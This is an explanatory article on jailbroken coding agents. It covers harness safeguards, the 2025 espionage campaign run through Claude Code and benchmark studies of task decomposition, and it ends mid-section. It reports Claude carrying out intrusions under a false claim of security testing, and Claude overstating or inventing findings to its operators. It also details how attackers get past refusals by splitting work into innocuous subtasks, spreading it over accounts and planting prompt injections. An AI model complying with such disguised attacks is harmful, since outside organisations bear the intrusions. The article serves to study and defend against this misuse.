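# Jailbroken coding agents as autonomous attack platforms: cases, causes and defences

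## How a coding agent works and who controls its safeguards

An agentic coding tool is a program in which a language model repeatedly writes code, runs commands and acts on the results. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer installs the tool and types a request in ordinary English, and the tool then works with little supervision, often through dozens of steps.

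The same ability can help attackers break into other people's computers. Since 2025 they have used coding agents against real organisations, including in an espionage campaign run through Claude Code that year. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse such work and add further filters, so the attackers first had to get past these safeguards. They often did so by claiming to be authorised security testers or by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Whether either trick works depends on what the model receives at each step and on which safeguards run on the attacker's own machine.

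### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only return text. Tools let it act, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. These are functions for tasks such as reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex turns text into action, and Claude Code follows the same pattern.

1. The program combines the user's instruction with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
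2. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
3. If the reply is a tool call, the program on the user's computer carries it out. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The program appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which again returns a message or a tool call.

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should). The model first replies with a tool call to run the tests. They return an error showing that a function that adds one month to a date gives the wrong answer for January 31. The model then calls tools to find the file that contains this function, read it, edit the faulty line, and run the tests again. They pass, the model writes a two-line summary, and the loop ends. The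 programmer never said which file to open, and each step depended on the result of the one before. On a bigger job, Bolin notes, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

An intruder works in much the same way as a coding agent, examining a system, reading what comes back and choosing the next step. An agent that can fix a failing test without guidance can use the same process to attempt an intrusion, provided the model complies.

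Codex sends the entire conversation with every request so that OpenAI's server doesn't need to store anything between requests. Beyond what it learned in training, the model's only information about the person giving it instructions comes from that text and the results of its tool calls.

### Harness, subagents and memory

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or scaffolding. Claude Code, for example, is a harness for the model Claude. The harness supplies the tools, stores the conversation, shortens it when it grows too long for the model, and writes much of what the model reads. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening items in the Codex prompt but writes only one of them, the system message. The tool definitions and the other instructions come from the program on the user's side. That program is open source, and users can connect it to any model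 server that follows the same interface.

Anthropic also offers a software kit that lets developers embed Claude Code's loop in other programs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the developer's own code then controls the tools, permissions and spending limits. A program can start an agent, read its answer and start the next one without human input.

A program or model that divides a job in this way is an orchestrator, and a model instance that receives one part of the job is a subagent. Claude Code has built-in subagents, mostly to save space in the main conversation, because a subagent keeps its long tool outputs in its own context and returns only a summary. A subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation unless the user asks for it to be copied. It receives a description of its task, but may not be told what the task is for. An attacker can use this separation to hide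 the purpose of the whole job from the model working on one part.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. A programmer might use it to connect an agent to a database or a bug tracker, and a security tester might use it to connect one to a vulnerability scanner. The sandbox in Codex, which limits what commands can access, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

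Each new Claude Code session begins without the history of earlier ones, so the harness loads persistent files at the start. One, CLAUDE.md, holds the user's standing instructions for a project, such as which test command to run or which naming style to follow. Another holds notes that Claude saves as it works, and the harness loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. These files save users from repeating themselves. The model also interprets every later request in light of them, and a user can write anything in them, including false claims.

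### Permission settings

A coding agent runs commands with the user's permissions, so a mistake can delete a year's work. Makers have added safeguards for this reason. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings. In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, it explores and proposes changes without editing the source files. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews each proposed action in the user's place and labels it allowed or forbidden. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default. Bypass mode removes almost all checks.

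When Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement, acknowledged that some developers had responded by turning the checks off altogether, and the new mode gave them a safer alternative.

Codex has two layers of safeguards. The operating system enforces a sandbox, which by default limits writing to the project folder and blocks commands from accessing the network. An approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval, for instance before running a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes an optional reviewer agent that can answer these requests instead of the user.

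### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to do what its training or safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks are strange, elaborate prompts, but task decomposition can use ordinary requests. It splits a harmful goal into subtasks that each look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the intent as becoming visible only when someone puts the steps back together. For example, querying a database, saving a file and posting a message are all routine office tasks, but doing them in a certain order with somebody else's customer records can amount to theft.

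In both cases the user is the attacker and the victims are third parties. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but an outsider plants instructions in material that the user's agent reads and follows. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the firm Tenet Security hid commands in fake error reports that developers' agents later fetched. The attack succeeded in 85% of tests. Outside the laboratory, such attacks still look rare on at least one large platform, the code-hosting site GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million items there for hidden text and found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests.

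The distinction matters because the honest user in the second case wants the safeguards to work. From here on, the subject is the malicious user, whom the safeguards have to stop even though some of them run on that user's computer.

### Who can switch a safeguard off

Permission settings are strong protection against a confused or hijacked model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the rules rather than the model, so no instruction in a prompt or memory file can change what the program allows. But the person who starts the program writes the rules. One launch option puts Claude Code into bypass mode, which turns off all but a few checks. The first time, a dialog warns the user and asks them to accept responsibility. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines without internet access. The most prominent remaining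 check protects the user's own files by prompting before commands that would delete their home or system folders. In Codex, a single setting removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI labels it "not recommended" in its table.

The sandbox exists to keep an agent from damaging its owner's machine, so it is not a design error that the owner can lift it. The owner may have good reason to do so, for example when a container already isolates the agent.

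It is less obvious whether the provider or the user controls auto mode. Anthropic's server now reviews actions on many connections, but the classifier's test is largely whether an action fits the user's wishes. It checks for steps that go beyond the request, touch infrastructure the user has not marked as trusted, or seem to come from hostile content the agent has read. By default, it blocks a number of things an intruder might want, such as opening a tunnel to the public internet or scanning neighbouring machines that the agent did not start. A user can clear many of the blocks by naming the blocked action precisely enough, and can leave auto mode to avoid the rest. Checking whether the agent stayed within the request does not help much when the request itself is the crime.

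Employers can take these choices away from their staff. Administrators can forbid Claude Code's bypass mode across an organisation, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox and limits its network access to approved destinations. These controls restrain a careless employee on a managed laptop, but attackers using their own machines are the administrators and can choose the settings themselves.

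The provider controls the safeguards that an attacker cannot reconfigure. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work at several layers, from writing usage policies and influencing training to real-time enforcement. Refusal training adjusts the model so that it declines harmful requests. Separate classifiers inspect the model's inputs or outputs and can stop a response. Account monitoring searches stored activity for signs of misuse, if necessary after the misuse has occurred. Access rules determine who may use the most capable models and who may use them with fewer blocks.

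| Safeguard | Where it operates | Whom it mainly protects | What a malicious user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | User's machine | The user | Switch it off |
| Permission prompts and rules | User's machine | The user | Switch them off |
| Auto mode's review of actions | User's machine or provider's server | The user | Choose another mode |
| Refusal training | Inside the model | The user and outsiders | Try a jailbreak |
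| Provider's misuse classifiers | Provider's server | Outsiders | Disguise or split the request |
| Account monitoring | Provider's records | Outsiders | Spread the work over several accounts |
| Access rules | Provider's account system | Outsiders | Lie about identity, or steal an account |

The lower four rows apply to requests that reach the provider. Three of these safeguards no longer apply when someone connects a harness to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The fourth, refusal training, is part of the downloaded model, though whoever runs it can try to remove it with further training.

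### Why security work is dual use

If a provider refused every request that looks like hacking, it would also refuse much of what defenders do. Security work is dual use, meaning it serves both attackers and defenders. An intruder looking for a way in can run the same vulnerability scan that a company runs on its own code to find and fix flaws. Companies also hire penetration testers to break in and report how they did it, and a convincing test has to resemble a real attack.

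In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories that the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 use to sort cybersecurity requests. They range from prohibited uses, such as ransomware and data theft, to benign ones, such as fixing known bugs and analysing logs, with two dual-use categories in between. The low-risk dual-use category includes searches of public information and the kind of vulnerability finding that other available tools can already do. The high-risk one covers developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), gaining higher privileges on a system and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic says security professionals do all of these things in their daily work, and that legitimate cases differ from crimes in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

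Neither fact is in the code, and the command is the same either way. The model can rely only on the user's claim, perhaps supported by a memory file that the same user wrote. An honest tester and an impostor would both type "I have permission to test this system". If the model accepts that claim, it will sometimes help an attacker, but if it ignores the claim, it is of little use to honest testers.

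Anthropic chose to block the high-risk category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could identify as legitimate. This burdens practitioners like Graham Helton, whose *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes an earlier block of this kind in Claude Code. Local settings could not lift that block, so Helton had to register with Anthropic, which granted approval for dual-use work a few days later.

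That check takes place outside the conversation, where a claim about identity can be tested against some evidence. Under the October 2026 rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants describe their security work and go through verification. The company normally requires data retention so that it can watch for misuse, and it may later narrow or withdraw access. Even so, it is still hard for software to distinguish attack from defence. The July scheme lists taking malware apart to study it as a benign use that the classifiers should allow, but in October the programme's help page still warned users without special access that malware analysis might trigger a block.

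## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 a group of hackers, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, told Claude that they were carrying out security tests, and Claude helped them break into companies and government agencies. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's 13-page report from that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

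The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four, and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims. It told the newspaper that the hackers had not breached the US government, but wouldn't say whether they had tried.

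Anthropic concluded "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic didn't explain in its report how it had identified the group, as noted in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), but Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, later gave several reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, added that they kept to Chinese lunch breaks, in sworn testimony to Congress transcribed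 in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Office hours suggest a time zone and perhaps salaried staff, but they don't identify a particular employer. The overlap in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking.

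### How the attackers organised the work

The operators built a framework around Claude Code instead of typing each request themselves. It was an orchestrator connected through MCP to a set of security tools. A person entered a target, and the framework started Claude instances and gave each a technical task, such as scanning a system or checking whether a stolen password worked. It collected the results and used them to choose the next tasks. It also recorded what the group had found in each attack and what remained to do, so an intrusion could pause and resume days later.

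Anthropic's description is unclear about Claude's role in this design. One passage describes Claude as the orchestrator, which splits the attack into tasks for subagents. The next describes it as the "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic tracks the attack. Both could be true of different parts of the framework. But if a Claude instance planned the whole attack, it saw much more than one harmless piece, and the false story about security testing must have played a larger part in getting it to comply.

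Nearly all the tools were open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group built a framework that connected them to each other and to Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part of the operation and needed the most human labour.

According to Graham, the attackers also created many accounts, each using separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets, and sent their traffic through a network that hid its origin. This made the campaign a distributed attack, one whose subtasks run in separate sessions or accounts. Anyone reviewing a single account would have seen only part of the campaign.

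### The two deceptions

To get past Claude's refusal training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that they pretended to be conducting security audits on the targets' behalf.

The other deception was task decomposition. Anthropic reports that each job the framework handed out looked legitimate on its own. Researchers have tested how far splitting alone can get an attacker, but this campaign used the two methods together. Some steps, such as writing code to exploit a flaw in a company's server, look like hacking even out of context, and a claim to be testing that server gives an innocent reason for them. The claim becomes less believable the more of the campaign is visible to the model, because few honest testers would work through 30 unrelated companies and governments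 at once. Splitting the work hid most of that activity from the model.

The pretence of a security test probably didn't hide everything, because Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is hard to explain as part of such a test. Anthropic has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how the operators worded that task or whether Claude ever objected.

At the hearing where Graham testified, Representative Seth Magaziner said that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise "an instant flag", but that would also flag honest testers who make the same request.

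### Who decided what

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People chose the targets and then stepped in mainly at a few points where the attack was about to escalate.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Whom to attack and what to tell Claude |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time and looked for weak points | Almost nothing once the work had started |
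| 3. Finding vulnerabilities | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploit code, and reported the results | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected credentials (passwords and similar proofs of identity) and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, then extracted and sorted the contents | Which data to take and keep |
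| 6. Documentation | Recorded discoveries, stolen credentials and progress | Nothing about the records themselves |

The records in the last phase let one operator take over from another. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the information it wanted.

Two worked examples show how much time Claude and the human operator each spent. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability, building an exploit and using it to get in. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. According to Anthropic, that review came last, after Claude had created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. The operator approved the final choice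 of data to steal, but Claude had already made many smaller decisions that no one reviewed.

### The estimate of 80 to 90%

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In a shorter summary published with the report, Anthropic says people were needed at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

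Anthropic could not watch the operators, so it inferred the percentage from the pace, number and pattern of their requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than a person could write them. Anthropic's summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later. Claude also took in far more data than it returned as text. Anthropic treats this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files, since a model mostly advising a person would have written more explanation.

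This is good evidence that software sent most of the requests, but it doesn't support an exact percentage, partly because Anthropic has not said what it counted. The report refers to tactical work in one sentence and to people's "total effort" in another, while Graham's written testimony refers to tasks. These measures can differ widely. If Claude runs 20 routine scans and a person then decides to break into a ministry, Claude has done 95% of the tasks, though the person made the most important decision. In the two timed examples, the human share of the hours is about 3 to 5%, assuming the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs.

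Requests to Claude show little of the work done elsewhere, such as building the framework or checking results by hand. Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed the results of the initial search for a target's systems before Claude moved on to penetration testing. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also saw a continuing human role, saying in The Star that the balance was shifting towards automation but that "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

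### What limited and exposed the attackers

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it hadn't, and that operators sometimes had to ask whether it was sure.

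Anthropic says the group therefore had to check all claimed results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting two to ten minutes, which is enough time to read a summary but usually not to test its claims. The timed examples may come from parts of the campaign that went smoothly, or the operators may have checked results outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

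Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, although the false role had hidden it long enough for the campaign to start. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company's automated defences include classifiers trained to detect cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams use to recognise malicious software. Within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, one of these systems raised an alert and human investigators took over.

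Magaziner asked why it had taken that long. Graham pointed to the hidden network, the small tasks and the claim of ethical testing. The hidden network weakened account monitoring, the small tasks weakened the classifiers, and the false claim weakened refusal training.

Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they found them. They also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. The bans cut the group off from Claude but could not remove the group from networks it had already entered. Where it had left hidden accounts or handed its access to another team, the victims had to find the intruders themselves, which made the warnings at least as important as the bans.

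Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. In November 2025 it was also building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier and developing ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

### What outside researchers doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the report, mostly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their own records to detect the same intruders. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that it described off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences could detect. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for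 technical information.

The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a specialist known as djnn, who complained that little in the report could be verified and that it didn't name the attackers' tools. The site contrasted the report with one published in October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which accused another apparently China-linked group of using language models and included indicators.

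Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had given its indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing may well have protected those partners, but it did not help hospitals or small manufacturers without such agreements, and it left independent researchers unable to check the account.

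Still, publishing the indicators would have settled only part of the argument. An internet address can help show that a break-in happened and perhaps who was behind it, but not whether a person or a model chose the commands. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for evidence closer to that question: prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to intervene. Anthropic has good reason not to publish prompts that worked, because other attackers could reuse them, but it could describe failures and count interventions without that risk.

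Other critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why attackers should get what they want from a model 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Part of the answer is that the attackers got nonsense too, and needed people to catch it. They had also put considerable effort into a framework that gave Claude its next instructions and a story that made refusals less likely. The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not of how often it succeeded.

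Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation when so few of the attacks worked. The attackers succeeded against four of 30 targets, or about 13%. A commentary in the trade publication SC Media noted that a low rate could mean either strong defences or a weak method. Nobody knows how many of the same organisations a human team would have breached. But an attacker who spends only minutes on each review can tolerate many failures, and four victims may be worthwhile for a small staff.

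The same article reported that many researchers compare AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that made attackers' work easier without making their attacks much more severe. Beaumont said the group had invented nothing new. Graham agreed that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques, so the dispute is about whether speed and scale matter on their own. Anthropic evidently thinks they do, because according to Aesop Academy (2026), it later gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 on the grounds that an agent had strung standard techniques together by itself.

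Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does stand to gain from the story, because it makes Claude look highly capable and supports policies the company favours. Graham used the case before Congress to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open-weight models. These interests are a reason to want outside evidence, but they don't show the account is false.

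### Later evidence

When SC Media published its commentary, no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed that China was responsible. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which many security teams use. According to the security firm SCYTHE, the campaign was one of four added in version 19, released in April 2026.

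MITRE attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group, a more cautious phrase than Anthropic's, and matches the group's actions to 26 techniques and sub-techniques. This list lets defenders compare the campaign with others. djnn had found that the original report lacked such a list, among other things. MITRE's entry shows that specialists found Anthropic's account useful enough to catalogue, but it cites Anthropic's report for every technique, so it adds no independent evidence that the events happened as Anthropic described them.

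There is evidence from outside Anthropic of a similar operation. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. The operators had used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to rework exploits, find ways past defences and create phishing pages. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial firms on three continents. Nothing in SC Media's account connects these servers with GTG-1002, and their contents can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90%.

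Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would be more likely to build something in-house than to use an American model whose maker could detect it. She suspected that the hackers wanted the publicity. Graham said they probably chose Claude for its ability to write code and work as an agent. The operators Hunt.io discovered had a Chinese model available and used Claude Code as well, so it seems less strange that GTG-1002 would take the same risk.

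In September 2026, Anthropic returned to the campaign in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Frameworks that anyone can download now provide much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build itself, which removes a large part of what Klein had called the hardest step.

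This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), security experts largely applauded the new report, although the report still gave no overall figures for how much misuse the company detects.

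## Why agents carry out attacks in pieces that they refuse whole

GTG-1002 both split its campaign into small jobs and lied about their purpose, so the case can't show how much the splitting achieved by itself. Researchers measure the effect of splitting alone by giving an agent the same harmful task once as a single request and once in pieces, then comparing how often it refuses and how often it finishes.

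The idea of splitting an attack into pieces is older than today's coding agents. Kothamasu and colleagues trace it to two papers on language models without tools: *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, and *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), by David Glukhov and colleagues. Both groups showed that such attacks were possible and argued for defences and tests against them. Someone who splits a question among several chats still has to act on the answers, whereas an agent carries out each subtask itself, so the harm is complete when the last one ends.

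### The DecompBench experiment

Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for an agent that can use a company's office systems, such as its database, file store, chat and code-hosting service. The tasks span eight categories, including data theft, financial crime, sabotage and tampering with audit records. A typical task involves two or three of these systems.

DecompBench built its harmful requests from individual steps, whereas earlier researchers had cut up existing harmful requests, which can leave pieces that still reveal the purpose or that no real attacker would use. The team wrote 101 outlines by hand, each showing which steps depend on which, and filled them in from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. GPT-4o then turned each filled-in outline into a request that stated only the goal, and the team checked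 every task by hand.

A valid task had to meet four criteria:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It needs several steps that depend on each other, so no single action completes it.
- Each subtask is harmless when viewed alone.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model without safety training. Otherwise an attacker could use such a model and would have no reason to split anything.

GPT-4o also split each task into three to nine routine-looking instructions, six on average. To test the third criterion, the team showed all 1,522 subtasks to three safety classifiers, without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. Each classifier labelled about 97% of them harmless.

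In the split version of the test, the researchers gave the agent one subtask at a time and cleared the conversation after each. Files and database entries from earlier subtasks stayed in place, so the attack could advance even though the model had no memory of the earlier steps, much as if the attacker had sent each subtask from a different account.

Each task had checkpoints, conditions that hold if the attack has worked, such as a particular new row in a database. Fixed rules decided three quarters of them, and GPT-4o judged the rest, such as whether a forged document looked plausible. An attack counted as a full success only if it passed every checkpoint, and the whole task counted as refused if the agent refused any subtask.

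### What splitting changed

The team ran seven models in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Six of them refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6% of the split ones. They fully succeeded at no more than 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7 to 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh, the small open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks.

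| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

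Agents succeed more often on split tasks partly because they refuse less and partly because splitting makes the work easier. GPT-5-mini accepted about 30 of the 253 whole tasks in an average run and completed none of them. Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted three quarters of the whole tasks, but its success rate still doubled when the tasks were split. The fall in refusals is therefore a better measure of how splitting affected the safeguard than the rise in success.

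When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent made an error, such as a malformed command or a value lost between subtasks. Refusals accounted for 3 to 32% of failures, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but the larger models also refused more of the split tasks. These extra refusals account for about a third of the gap in completed attacks between the Claude models and about half of the gap between the GPT models.

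As a control, the team gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. It refused none of them, but it passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints and fully completed no task. An attacker would therefore do better to split the work and give the pieces to a stronger model that has had safety training than to rely on this one.

The control provides little evidence about stronger models that seldom refuse. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 known vulnerabilities, asking each to explain a flaw, demonstrate it and write a working exploit. Three recent open-weight models almost never refused and succeeded on 59 to 64% of the riskier requests whose results the researchers could check. An attacker with one of these models may not need to split an attack into pieces.

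DecompBench has other limits. The agents worked in test copies of the services, filled with invented data and with no security team to notice a strange invoice. Nearly half the tasks involve audit tampering or financial crime, and only 12 of the 101 outlines concern unauthorised access, so most of the tasks resemble the work of a dishonest employee more than that of an intruder who has to break in first. The reliance on GPT-4o as the only model judge is a smaller problem. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of 150 sampled judgements, and errors on that scale couldn't produce a rise from zero to more than 40%.

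### How small refusal rates add up

Suppose a model refuses each of *n* subtasks with probability *p*, independently of the others. All the subtasks get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the attack meets at least one refusal with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The three classifiers flagged about 3% of DecompBench's subtasks. For *p* = 3% and *n* = 6, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97^6, or about 17%, which is close to the highest refusal rate for split tasks in the table. The lowest rate, 1.8%, corresponds to a model that refuses about 0.3% of subtasks.

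The same formula shows why stricter screening of single requests is a poor remedy. To stop 90% of six-part attacks, a model would have to refuse each subtask with a probability of about 32%. Because these subtasks look like ordinary office work, the model would also refuse roughly a third of the honest requests that resemble them.

The formula assumes that refusals are independent, which is probably not quite true. If a few badly disguised attacks attract most of the refusals, fewer attacks meet a refusal than the formula predicts. An attacker can also reword a refused subtask and try again. But splitting a task more finely gives the model more chances to refuse. With 20 subtasks and the same 3% refusal rate per subtask, the attack meets a refusal 46% of the time, unless the smaller pieces also look more innocent. The DecompBench results don't show which effect is larger, because success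 rates show no consistent trend with the number of subtasks and the longer attacks were also different tasks.

### A purpose that no single request contains

Refusal rates were low mainly because a subtask doesn't reveal the attacker's intent. After the researchers cleared the history, the model could see nothing that revealed what the other subtasks were for.

GLM-5.3's results show how much refusal depends on a stated purpose. The model refused 90% of DecompBench's whole tasks but none of the 1,290 requests from Saebo and colleagues, which included 430 for working exploits. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different harnesses and kinds of task. Still, DecompBench's whole tasks describe a crime, while an exploit request describes a technical result without identifying who wants it.

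Models can fail to recognise an attack split into pieces even when they can see all the earlier pieces. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts covering 13 kinds of malicious code, such as ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. About a third of the prompts were conversations that approached the goal in up to five steps, with all earlier turns visible to the model. GPT-4o's rejection rate was 45 percentage points lower for these conversations than for single requests, and Claude 3 Haiku's was 37.5 points lower. Some of that drop may come from other jailbreak techniques, which the team mixed into both kinds of prompt.

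Zhou and colleagues then trained nine open-weight models on their examples, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Rejection rates rose by about 25 percentage points on average. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, rejected 79.8% of the malicious prompts, up from 49.0%, while its score on ordinary programming exercises barely changed. Its rejection rate for logic bombs, malicious code that waits for a trigger, rose from 38% to 71%, although the team had left that category out of the training.

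This is a substantial gain, but one in five malicious prompts still got through. The team measured usefulness on ordinary programming exercises, not on legitimate security work, so the results don't show how many defenders the trained model would refuse to help. The training can only help a model detect a malicious purpose that builds up within one conversation, so an attacker can avoid detection by starting a new one.

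More recent models sometimes do refuse a request because of the earlier conversation. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put 75 real questions from a public security forum to eight models, first directly and then after a dialogue that worked through the task in stages. Full compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Among the answers that changed from help to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed helpful.

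This result is compatible with MoCHA because the dialogues written by Yang and colleagues included the original request, so the purpose was never hidden. The stages gave the models more evidence of where the conversation was going. The effect varied, with two of the eight models becoming more helpful, and the added caution also led models to refuse some harmless requests.

In a small trial, Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra keep its conversation history between the stages of 50 tasks. This made little difference, with total refusals going from 44 to 41. A model that has the earlier stages in its history can connect the pieces, but the history doesn't ensure that it will.

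### Permission that the agent cannot check

Splitting an attack into small tasks doesn't disguise every step, so attackers such as GTG-1002 also claim to have permission to test the system. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that an agent has no reliable way to verify such a claim.

They propose that an agent should examine the target before deciding whether to help. It would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always help with obvious practice systems, and judge everything else by context. To test current agents against this rule, they inserted pages with deliberate flaws into realistic versions of websites from the four protected sectors.

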